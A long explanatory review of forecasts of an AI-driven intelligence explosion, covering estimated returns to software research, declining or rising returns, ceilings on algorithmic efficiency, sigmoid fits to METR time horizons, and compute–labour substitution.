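| Image recognition | 9 months | 13 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 18 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 2 years | 8 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

High returns do not require fast progress. SAT solvers improved much more slowly than image recognition, but they have the highest estimated returns because so few people joined the field. That estimate also rests on the weakest data. Its source reported that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues converted this into a doubling every two years by assuming that hardware had improved at the classic rate of Moore's law. The reinforcement-learning figure measures how much training data a system needs, which is a different kind of efficiency from A. The starting assumptions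 visibly affected the linear programming estimate, which is 1.08, while simply dividing the growth rates gives 1.51.

Stockfish's more detailed data give an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β in chess, with a standard error of 0.15, which is slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than the others and considers it weak evidence against an explosion. The data at least show that effort matters, since a law in which testing has no effect on progress fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). The US productivity data do not rule out that research has no effect (p = 0.13).

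The direction of cause and effect in chess is less certain. Developers may run more tests when they expect improvements, which could bias the estimate in either direction, and Erdil and colleagues found no good way to correct for this. The input is also the number of tests run on computers, which resembles research compute more than research labour. Even a precise estimate would therefore be of little help in predicting what happens when labour alone multiplies.

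Ho and Whitfill extended the method to language models, but counted papers instead of authors to give more productive researchers more weight. They selected papers that OpenAlex labels as both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimates for language models, image recognition and reinforcement learning were all above 1. The estimate for language models was the highest, and its entire 90% interval was above 1.

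### An estimate from OpenAI's inputs

Training a language model takes engineers and chips as well as publishable ideas, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns from the inputs of a single company. If software has improved at a constant rate, then:

λ/β = growth of A / (α × growth of L + (1 − α) × growth of K)

They used OpenAI's continuous growth rates since late 2022, which were 0.85 a year for staff and 1.3 for spending on compute. For A they used a growth rate of 1.1, or tripling each year. They based the labour weight on OpenAI's 2024 budget, which put $700 million into salaries and $1 billion into research compute. Compute is 59% of that total. Counting only research staff and including pay in shares raises the figure to about 75%. They averaged the two percentages, which gives labour a weight of one third.

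These numbers give returns of 0.96. The budget share hardly affects this result because staff and compute both grew quickly, and returns stay between 0.93 and 0.99 across the range of shares considered. The share matters far more for the labour-only returns, which are about 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that a labour weight of one third would put all their estimates below the threshold, including those from paper counts.

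With these values, the thousandfold increase in researchers has a very different effect. If λ remains 0.6, β is about 0.63 and progress speeds up fourfold. Even if labour keeps growing with A, the pace returns to its old level after 1.6 years and a 25-fold gain. That gain would have taken just under three years at the old pace, so the extra researchers bring progress forward by little more than a year.

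The company-based estimate is probably too low, because OpenAI also uses ideas from universities and other companies. Ho and Whitfill expect that labour and compute grew more slowly in academia, so including it would lower the measured growth in inputs and raise the estimated returns. But they also mention that outside ideas may be of limited use to a leading laboratory, since nobody knows whether they will work at its scale. The estimates based on paper counts and company inputs fall on opposite sides of 1 mainly because they include different research effort.

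Tadepalli published a newer estimate in October 2026, based on how efficiently AI systems run. He finds returns of 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, which covers both the company-based figure and most of the estimates from author counts.

Eth and Davidson's best guess is higher, at 1 to 4. They start with figures such as the 1.4 for image recognition and raise them to account for post-training and greater capability, each of which might double the returns. The estimate behind the shared calibration was also raised for both reasons. For post-training, they cite an informal estimate from Anthropic, an AI company, that the improvements were equivalent to tripling training compute each year, about the same gain as from better training algorithms. They also compare software with computer hardware, where Davidson had earlier estimated returns of about 7, or 5 for recent graphics chips.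 Those hardware figures may be too high because they include savings from mass production and factory experience, not just from research.

### How far a constant exponent can stretch

The strongest argument for a constant exponent is practical, because whether progress explodes then depends on a single ratio that forecasters can estimate from human research before AI takes over the work. If the exponents change, forecasters also need numbers they cannot estimate from past data.

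There are also theoretical reasons to expect something like a power law. Researchers tend to find the easy ideas first, and an idea usually improves efficiency by some percentage, whatever the starting level. If the difficulty of the remaining problems varies over many orders of magnitude, researchers should solve roughly the same number of them with each doubling of cumulative effort, and software efficiency would then double a fixed number of times. Eth and Davidson point to similar regularities elsewhere, such as the costs of solar panels and transistors, which fell by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production over several orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that this evidence concerns manufacturing volume more than research, and that a wrong choice of formula could overturn their whole analysis.

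The law's main weakness is that nobody has checked it for inputs that grow as fast as the test assumes. If research grows at the US rate of 5.15% a year, a thousandfold increase would take nearly 140 years, and the productivity data cover less than a thirtyfold rise. Stockfish's testing grew faster, at 23% a year, but that was only about an eightfold increase over a decade. The formula also sets no limit on the speed of progress, so it implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in a few hours.

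Tadepalli objects that the law adds all labour into one total, which implies that some number of first-year computer science students could outperform Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system would equal a strong one. Ho and Whitfill remark that endless copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. They are unsure whether correcting for this would raise or lower the estimated returns. Greater intelligence may be worth far more to research than greater numbers, which would raise the returns. But if forecasters measured software by the intelligence it produces, past progress might look much slower, which would lower them.

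The exponents must also change eventually, since no software can become infinitely efficient. Eth and Davidson expect returns to fall to zero as software approaches its physical limits, but they don't know how early the decline begins. On the shared calibration, a rise in β from 0.25 to 0.3 would be enough to stop the acceleration.

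## Exponents that change as software improves

Forecasts depend on when the exponents start to change and in which direction. Returns could fall as good ideas run out, or rise for a while because better AI systems do better research.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models two quantities that can each vary with the capability level. The "recursive gain" is the boost that stronger AI gives to later research, and the "frontier hardness" is the rate at which direct improvements become less productive as capability advances. Two unconstrained curves can produce almost any future, so a numerical forecast needs a simpler rule for how they vary.

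### A straight-line decline

The best-known rule is the linear decline in Forethought's simulations. Labour-only returns fall by the same amount with each doubling and reach zero at the limit, so they are at half their starting value after half the doublings.

The rule works through doubling times. As under a constant exponent, rising difficulty lengthens each one by a factor of 2^β and the extra AI labour shortens it by a factor of 2^(λα). Since β equals λα divided by labour-only returns, the two effects combine into one formula:

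next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(λα × (1/returns − 1))

A simulation calculates one doubling time, lowers the returns by the fixed amount, and repeats. With the shared calibration, where λα is 0.3, each doubling at first takes 3.4% less time than the one before, as before. When returns have fallen to 0.6, the next doubling takes 15% longer than the previous one, and at 0.12 it takes 4.6 times as long.

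Because λα stays fixed, the whole decline in returns comes from a rise in the difficulty exponent, β. This exponent starts at 0.25 and reaches 0.3 when returns are 1, 0.5 halfway to the limit, and 2.5 nine tenths of the way there. A linear fall in returns therefore requires β to rise slowly at first and very steeply near the limit.

### The thousandfold increase

If the limit lies 11 orders of magnitude (36.5 doublings) above the software level at the time of the jump, each doubling lowers returns by 0.033. Returns fall below 1 after a sixth of those doublings, when software is about 68 times better than at the start.

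The jump in labour shortens the doubling time to 29 days, as before. If labour then grows with A, the doubling time falls to just under 26 days before it lengthens again. At its peak, progress is about 14% faster than right after the jump, or 12% faster if returns fall continuously instead of once per doubling. As with a constant exponent, the feedback loop adds little to the jump at first.

With declining returns, the first thousandfold gain in software takes just under nine months, compared with eight under a constant exponent. A millionfold gain takes 20 months instead of 14. After 2.3 years, when the constant exponent predicts an infinite gain, the gain with declining returns is several millionfold. Progress slows to its pace before the jump after about three and a half years, and a billionfold gain takes roughly ten years.

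If labour stays at its new level instead of growing, the boost lasts 2.6 years and produces a gain of about 1,200-fold, compared with 3.2 years and 4,000-fold under a constant exponent.

Doubling the starting returns from 1.2 to 2.4 raises the first year's software improvement from four orders of magnitude to about ten, because progress accelerates faster and for longer. With the higher starting value, returns stay above 1 for more than half the distance to the limit, and the pace peaks at over five times its level after the jump.

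Forecasts with a constant exponent depend on high returns lasting. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a version of the general law without research compute, in which growth accelerates if λ is larger than β. If λ exceeds β by 0.39, the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings, a 360-fold gain in software. This requires λ to stay above β throughout, but on the shared calibration with declining returns, the difference falls to zero after six doublings.

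### Where the starting value comes from

Davidson and Houlden started with the image-recognition estimate of 1.4 and adjusted it to 2.8, then to 4, 3, 1.7 and finally 1.2, their median. The evidence is much stronger for some of these adjustments than for others.

The first step converts training efficiency into research labour. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings of the number of AI researchers, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden chose 2. The 1.45-fold increase for post-training is a judgement based on weighing faster thinking against the limits of improving a finished model.

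The cut from 4 to 3 to account for experimental compute no longer growing is small because the most important experiments are about as large as leading models' training runs. Those runs have grown along with the compute supply, so laboratories were never able to do many more experiments of that size.

Cutting returns from 3 to 1.7 removes the effect of easy improvements that researchers may have been finding at each new scale of hardware. Davidson and Houlden estimated this effect by comparing two doubling times for image recognition. The usual estimate is nine months, but a method that holds capability fixed gives 16 months, so they multiplied returns by 9/16. Language models may need a larger cut, because Epoch AI thinks a few scale-dependent innovations may have produced much of their measured gain.

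The last step, from 1.7 to 1.2, uses the straight-line decline. With the limit about ten orders of magnitude away, the value falls by 0.17 per order of magnitude, and Davidson and Houlden subtracted this amount three times to account for progress up to 2030. The forecast therefore uses the assumption twice, in the starting value and again in the simulation.

The two uses are not quite consistent. In a variant that begins before full automation, returns start at 1.7 and the limit is 14 orders of magnitude away. Along the straight line, returns fall to 1.34, not 1.2, after the first three orders of magnitude. If the thousandfold test started from 1.34, the pace would peak roughly 30% above the initial jump.

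To check the median, Davidson and Houlden made a separate estimate that counts only the efficiency of running AI systems and leaves out gains in capability, which are harder to convert into labour. This estimate gave returns of 1 to 2.

### Three years of progress in one

Since every input is uncertain, Forethought ran the model many times, drawing values at random from its ranges for labour-only returns, the initial acceleration, the distance to the limit and λα (0.15 to 0.6). It then calculated the share of runs in which software improvements alone produced a given amount of AI progress in a short time.

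| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden advise rounding these figures to one significant figure, which gives about 60% for three years of progress in one year and about 20% for ten years of progress in one year. The years measure overall AI progress, half of which they attribute to software and half to compute. Three years of overall progress from software alone therefore requires six years' worth of software progress. For comparison, three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model.

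The 60% figure depends heavily on the assumed initial acceleration. Fitting six years of software progress into one requires an average pace six times the old one. The initial acceleration ranges from 2-fold to 32-fold, and in 60% of runs it is above sixfold before any feedback begins. High returns lift some of the slower runs to six years of progress, and low returns leave some of the faster ones short of it. On the shared calibration with declining returns, the first year brings a little over four years of overall progress.

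Ten years of progress in one year is harder to reach, because it requires an average pace 20 times the old one. The initial jump alone exceeds that pace in only 17% of runs. The other runs get there only if returns are high enough for progress to keep accelerating and the limit is far enough away to allow it.

Davidson and Houlden also simulated a gradual transition, in which AI assistance speeds up software progress by 10% at first and reaches its full effect over five years. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, at 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rose to 32%. They attribute the rise to the higher starting returns and more distant limit they used for this variant.

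In a rough comparison, their model gives about a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid progress towards superintelligence. In that forecast, about six years of progress happen in eight months.

### Why returns might fall

A constant β already accounts for improvements getting harder to find. Declining returns require the difficulty to grow faster and faster.

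Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and amount of data. These examples show that β is positive. They could also point to declining returns, because each correction can be made only once. If past progress came partly from one-off corrections, difficulty will rise more steeply once they run out. But if researchers keep discovering new kinds of correction, the overall exponent could stay constant for a long time. Davidson and Houlden argue that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field.

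Cunningham and colleagues describe a more specific mechanism. Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, and AI helps to improve only one of them. If A1 and A2 are the efficiencies of the two processes, overall efficiency follows from:

1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

Suppose the process that AI can improve, with efficiency A2, uses 90% of the compute at first. Making it ten times as efficient reduces the total compute needed to 19% of the original, so A rises 5.3-fold. Another tenfold improvement raises A only another 1.7-fold, because the other process now uses most of the compute. Even if the improved process needed no compute at all, A could rise no more than tenfold in total.

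When A2 rises by 1%, A rises by a percentage equal to that process's share of the total cost. In the example, this share falls from 0.9 to 0.47 after the first tenfold improvement and to 0.08 after the second. The feedback loop weakens as the share falls, even if the process keeps getting easier to improve. Growth speeds up and then stalls unless AI learns to improve the neglected process too.

This bottleneck would not show up in past data. If human researchers improved both processes at the same pace, each process kept its share of the cost and A grew at that pace too. The bottleneck appears only when AI improves one process much faster than the other.

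A spurt can also end because the process AI improves is already close to its limit. For example, if the programs that carry out calculations on a chip use 50% of its capacity, they can improve by a factor of two at most. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making models run faster, and less with new model architectures, which take far more to test.

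A 2026 experiment by METR fits this pattern. AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. The evidence is limited because the agents' curve comes from a single run. The curve also shows the effect of spending more on the same AI system, whereas the forecasts depend on what happens as the systems improve.

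### Why returns might rise

Recent AI systems have helped research much more than earlier ones did, which motivates the opposite case. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

They tried to measure how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many AI benchmarks. They estimated that progress accelerates on its own if each additional point makes research at least 15% more productive. They then compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported in a 2026 survey that AI had made them about four times as productive. If the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by 9%. Reaching the 15%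 threshold would have required a gain of more than ninefold over the same 16 points.

The 9% is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and engineering is only one part of research. It is also an average, and the latest points may have been worth more than the first. When Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at making decisions in AI research, its 2025 models did better 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

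Some of this rise will end with full automation. AI's contribution grows quickly while it takes over human tasks, but eventually there are none left to take over. The thousandfold test begins at that point. Returns will keep rising after that only if the usefulness of better AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the remaining problems.

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), ideas become harder to find while research taste improves. Research taste is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results, so better taste gets more out of each experiment. Better coding helps less and less, because the supply of compute for experiments limits what extra code can achieve. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of capabilities takes less time than the last, even without more compute.

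The simulations range from superintelligence within months to an explosion that stalls until more compute arrives. With one forecaster's settings, the model gives a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three years. Only some of the model's inputs have an empirical basis, and the rest are intuitive guesses. Davidson and Houlden's method uses firmer data, but those data describe efficiency gains, and taste may matter more.

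A small rise in returns can reverse a forecast. Suppose labour-only returns start at 0.9, a level at which progress would fizzle if they stayed constant, and each doubling of software adds 0.033 instead of subtracting it. After the jump the pace slips by about 4%, but returns pass 1 once software has improved eightfold. Growth then accelerates and becomes infinite in less than two years, sooner than with constant returns of 1.2. The 0.033 increase is arbitrary, chosen to mirror the decline on the shared calibration, and no data yet support one value over another.

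### Other shapes

Davidson and Houlden call their straight line "very specific" and mention two alternatives, a late or an early collapse of returns. Both are easy to test on the shared calibration. For the late collapse, suppose returns stay at 1.2 until the last order of magnitude. The results are then the same as with a constant exponent up to that point. For the early collapse, suppose returns stay at 1.2 for the first tenfold gain and then drop permanently to 0.6.

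| Gain in software since the jump | Constant at 1.2 | Straight-line fall from 1.2 | Early drop to 0.6 | Steady rise from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| Thousandfold | 8 months | 9 months | 1 year | 10 months |
| Millionfold | 14 months | 20 months | 5 years | 17 months |
| Billionfold | 18 months | 10 years | 20 years | 20 months |

The shape hardly matters for the first tenfold gain, and for a thousandfold gain it changes the date by about four months. The size of the initial jump matters much more over that range. For a billionfold gain, the shape largely determines the date, and the straight line gives a date more than eight years later than a late collapse.

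The break could be even sharper if better algorithms need larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of A and training compute. Better algorithms raise capability proportionally until A catches up with training compute, and then add nothing. As long as training compute stayed ahead of A, the break would not appear in past data.

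They also give a reason to doubt that such a break is inevitable. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because companies kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have an incentive to look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

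## A ceiling on software efficiency

If returns to research hold steady until software is almost at its limit, progress follows a constant exponent most of the way and then stops abruptly. The logistic form, which multiplies the general law by (1 − A/Amax), describes this case.

In its simplest version, the logistic form is exponential growth with a small correction. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

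rate of change of A = kA − kA²/Amax

While A is small, the second term is negligible and A grows exponentially at the rate k. As A approaches Amax, the second term approaches the size of the first and growth stops. Ord points out that such a correction could also end faster-than-exponential growth. A formula that predicts infinite capability might then fit closely until AI came near an upper bound. It would hold only briefly, but over many orders of magnitude of progress.

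The logistic form differs from the straight-line decline in returns mainly by slowing growth later. Suppose the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away and software has covered half of them. Returns have fallen by half under the straight-line rule, but the logistic term has lowered growth by only 0.0003%, because A is still a tiny fraction of Amax. The logistic term lowers growth by 10% when software is one order of magnitude below the ceiling, and by 50% when software is at half the ceiling.

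### The thousandfold increase

On the shared calibration, with labour growing in proportion to A and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude up, software efficiency doubles every 29 days just after the jump. Growth then speeds up until A reaches 1/21 of the ceiling, when the doubling time is ten days. Software efficiency gains ten orders of magnitude in about 1.6 years, which takes it to 10% of the ceiling, and it reaches 90% less than two months later. A billionfold gain takes 18 months, compared with ten years under the straight-line decline.

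Moving the ceiling changes the size of the explosion much more than its length.

| Height of the ceiling, in orders of magnitude | Peak growth rate, relative to just after the jump | Time to reach 90% of the ceiling | Time for the same gain at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 months | 2 years |
| 2 | 1.04 | 8 months | 4 years |
| 6 | 1.6 | 15 months | 12 years |
| 11 | 2.9 | 21 months | 23 years |
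| 16 | 5.2 | 24 months | 33 years |

Every row starts with labour-only returns of 1.2 and produces nearly the same past record. But if the ceiling is only one order of magnitude away, software efficiency (A) has already passed its point of fastest growth, so progress slows from the first day. The thousandfold increase in labour then does little more than bring forward two years of ordinary progress.

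If labour stays fixed at its new level, software efficiency rises 4,000-fold before the boost wears off. A ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away makes no visible difference to that gain, but one less than about four orders of magnitude away would end the boost early.

### Estimates from human learning

Forethought's range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude comes from two comparisons. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate AI research will need about 10^28 calculations to train. They put a human lifetime of learning at about 10^24, four orders of magnitude less. Because both numbers are uncertain, they allow for a gap of two to six orders of magnitude.

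They then estimate how far human learning falls short of the best possible learning by listing its handicaps and guessing how much removing each one would help.

| Handicap of human learning | Possible gain |
|---|---|
| Too little data for the size of the brain | 10 to 100,000× |
| Little of the data is relevant to the job | 3 to 10× |
| Poor quality of teaching material | 3 to 300× |
| Physical constraints, such as slow signals between brain regions | 3 to 100× |
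| Useful mutations scattered across different people | 3 to 10× |
| Flaws in the learning method that evolution found | 3 to 30× |
| Coordination through slow, imprecise language | 3 to 10× |

Only the first row is based on a calculation. The brain has roughly 10^14 connections, and at one data point per second it takes in about 10^9 data points in 30 years. Under Chinchilla scaling, a language model should be trained on about 20 pieces of text per parameter. By that standard, the brain would need about two million times as much data as it gets. A smaller network trained on more data could then match the brain with about 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute. Davidson and Houlden caution that the brain might follow a completely different scaling rule.

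Multiplying the low guesses gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ones gives about 14. Davidson and Houlden found the high figure extreme and suspected that some rows count the same gain twice, so they lowered it to 10. Adding the gap between AI and human learning gives a range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They suggest that removing the brain's physical constraints or improving its learning method could yield even larger gains than their upper guesses.

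The estimate also doesn't quite measure the ceiling on A. A is defined by how little compute a fixed capability needs, whereas Davidson and Houlden ask how much more capability a fixed amount of compute could produce. The difference is large at the top of their range, which is sixteen orders of magnitude. Reducing 10^28 calculations by that much leaves 10^12, which a phone can do in about a second, and it is hard to believe anyone could train an expert AI researcher with so few. It is easier to imagine 10^28 calculations producing a vastly more capable system.

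The simulations draw the distance to the limit evenly from the whole range, so no run has a ceiling closer than six orders of magnitude. Others think the room for improvement could be much smaller. Davidson and Houlden cite Erdil and Barnett, who in 2025 doubted that an explosion would last more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. The simulations give a 60% chance of three years of AI progress in one year, which requires six years' worth of software progress. On the shared calibration, a ceiling two orders of magnitude away leaves room for only about four years' worth, so including such close ceilings would lower the 60% figure.

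### Observed gains and the limits of components

No one has observed an efficiency gain close to six orders of magnitude at a fixed capability, which Davidson and Houlden give as a reason to doubt their own estimate. The largest gain they found in Epoch AI's data was two orders of magnitude in three years, for reaching GPT-2's level. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold gain for the same model over seven years, or just under three orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues extrapolate a 22,000-fold gain, or a little over four orders of magnitude, but Gundlach and colleagues could reproduce only a small part of it in experiments.

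These figures are weak evidence for a low ceiling, because the field is young. If efficiency triples each year, a gain of six orders of magnitude takes more than 12 years, and a gain of 11 orders takes 23. Modern deep learning only began with AlexNet in 2012, so at that rate researchers haven't had time to achieve most of the gains in Forethought's range.

Some components of AI software have limits that engineers can calculate. For example, chip programs that already use half of a chip's capacity can improve by at most a factor of two, or 0.3 orders of magnitude. When improvements to different components multiply, the overall ceiling in orders of magnitude is the sum of the components' ceilings, so the total can be high even if one component's limit is low. But a gain of 11 orders of magnitude would have to come almost entirely from better learning methods and data, whose limits nobody knows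 how to calculate.

Capability could also have its own ceiling. Cunningham and colleagues note that A might keep accelerating while AI capabilities did not, because each efficiency gain would add less capability than the last.

### Why early data cannot locate the top

If software is at 40% of its ceiling, the logistic term slows growth by 40%. The slow end of the 95% interval in Ho and colleagues' estimate of past progress is also about 40% below the central figure. So the slowdown might not be as large as the measurement error until software is within a factor of 2.5 of its ceiling. Faster growth in research effort could hide the slowdown for longer.

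Epidemiologists face the same problem with better data. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) studied whether the peak of an epidemic can be forecast while cases are still rising. They fitted a standard infection model, extended to include lockdowns, to Spain's daily count of active COVID-19 cases up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the data well, but its 95% interval for future cases included both a flattening curve and continued exponential growth. It gave a 26% chance that the lockdown would produce a peak at all, and the peak arrived about three weeks later. Stricter measures from 30 March may have helped, so the outcome doesn't prove the forecast wrong.

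Castro and colleagues then removed measurement error by generating artificial data from the model. The possible futures still spread out rapidly, because tiny differences in the estimated parameters grow exponentially. More data did not always narrow the range. They also showed that a bend in the curve can be misleading, because an epidemic may slow down and then settle into exponential growth at a lower rate. Similarly, a slowdown in software progress might mean that the ceiling is near, or only that research effort is growing more slowly.

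Studies that fitted S-curves directly to outbreaks found that the final size becomes clear only around the turning point, when new cases stop rising. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak*, which analyzed SARS in Toronto in 2003, found that turning points became detectable 5 to 10 days after they happened. Its estimate of the second wave's final case count was 223 with data up to 25 May, 271 four days later, and about 249 once it settled in June.

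Evidence from outside the fitted curve can improve a forecast. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* found that forecasts of the 2015–2016 Zika outbreak in Brazil improved when researchers used the scarcity of mosquitoes from May onward to fix the turning point in advance. The comparison with human learning provides similar outside evidence for software, but it is far less precise than the seasonal timing of mosquitoes.

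### Sigmoid fits to AI capabilities

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted an S-curve, or sigmoid, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. METR had described the same series as exponential, with the horizon doubling about every seven months. The fitted sigmoid stopped getting steeper on 6 June 2025, its inflection point. A sigmoid levels off at twice its height at the inflection point, so the fit implied that horizons would never exceed about twice their mid-2025 level.

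The sigmoid's mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted the sigmoid by minimising errors in the horizon itself, which the score also measures, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. The score depends mostly on the few latest models, whose horizons are by far the longest. On the logarithmic scale, METR's exponential explained 98% of the variation.

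Ge and colleagues also proposed a model that multiplies two S-curves, one for an AI model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. Its first inflection point is in November 2024 and its second is in June 2026. Its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. They said they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, and they accepted that continued exponential growth was plausible.

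Their mathematical result is more useful for thinking about ceilings than either fit. They proved that a product of many S-curves, each starting later than the one before, grows exponentially at first and then slows gradually as its components level off one at a time. In their approximation, the product is still growing at about 71% of its early rate when it is halfway to its limit in orders of magnitude, while the logistic form has barely slowed at that point. Software progress is more likely to stop abruptly if all the components reach their limits together.

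New models soon contradicted the single S-curve. In March, Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cited the next model released after the Wharton team's analysis to argue that forecasters tend to expect trends to level off too early. Its other examples were energy forecasters, who repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to level off, and the United Nations, which did the same with falling birth rates. A later version of the sigmoid paper, *Position*, still claimed that the inflection point had passed.

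By November 2026 the two-curve forecast was failing too. METR's updated series, which has longer and more open-ended tasks, appears in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. This is almost twice the long-run pace, while the forecast had horizons levelling off by then.

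The exact horizons are much less certain than the trend. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the model was close to the limit of what the test could measure. METR (2026) disclosed in January that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for such errors. A systematic error in human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

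The new results rule out the plateaus that Ge and colleagues projected, but an S-curve with a higher plateau can still fit the longer series. Human working time is also just one possible measure of a task's difficulty, and a different measure could give the curve a different shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a critique of METR's chart from October, reanalyses the data with new models and examines how useful time horizons are for measuring AI capabilities.

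Estimates of AI progress also depend on the choice of tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations in the new tests useful. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated time horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured, which also grew much more slowly between June and October.

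Even a perfect capability series would reveal little about the ceiling on A, because time horizons also lengthen when companies spend more on training compute. Evidence from inside a laboratory is more direct. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's review of Anthropic as finding no strong diminishing returns so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check the basis for this finding. The logistic form also predicts this finding for any ceiling more than about one order of magnitude away.

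*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* recommends Lindy's law to forecasters who know nothing about the process behind a trend. The law assumes that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. If it has lasted t years, the chance that it ends within s more years is s/(t + s). For AI progress since 2019, this gives a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years. For the 12 years of the made-up record, it gives about a 15% chance that steady growth ends within one more order of magnitude and 26% within two. These figures include every way a trend can end, such as a fall in investment, so the chance of a ceiling that close should be lower. They also depend on the starting date, a choice the essay describes as somewhat arbitrary.

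## Compute and labour as complements or substitutes

Software progress can stop accelerating well before software reaches its ceiling if the number of AI researchers grows but the supply of chips for their experiments doesn't. How soon this happens depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The forecasts so far all used the Cobb-Douglas function, in which each 1% rise in labour raises research effort by the same percentage each time, however scarce compute becomes. If the elasticity of substitution σ is even slightly below 1, a fixed supply of compute caps research effort, however much labour is added.

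### The cap on research effort

In units where labour and compute both start at 1, fixing compute reduces the CES function to:

R = (α × L^ρ + 1 − α)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks as labour grows. At ρ = −1, for example, it equals 1/L, so a thousandfold increase in labour reduces it to 0.001. With unlimited labour the first term vanishes, and research effort reaches its cap:

maximum R = (1 − α)^(1/ρ)

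With equal weights (α = 0.5) and ρ = −0.2, this is 0.5^(−5), or 32, so even an infinite number of researchers could not raise research effort more than 32-fold.

The table shows the effect of the thousandfold increase in labour. The last two columns use λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, and labour keeps growing with A after the jump.

| ρ | σ | Rise in research effort | Cap on research effort | Immediate rise in pace | Software gain before the pace returns to normal |
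|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 31.6× | None | 7.9× | Never returns |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 17.6× | 1,024× | 5.6× | About 1,000,000× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10.4× | 32× | 4.1× | 2,200× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9× | 5.7× | 2.6× | 60× |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× | 1.5× | 5× |

At ρ = −0.2, progress speeds up about fourfold, then starts slowing on the first day. A 1% rise in labour adds 0.5% to research effort before the jump but only 0.2% afterwards, because labour has become so plentiful relative to compute. Labour-only returns therefore fall from 1.2 to 0.48. Software still improves about 30-fold in the first year, but a thousandfold gain takes 2.9 years, compared with eight months under the Cobb-Douglas function. Progress returns to its original pace after about three and a half years, by which time software has improved by 3.3 orders of magnitude.

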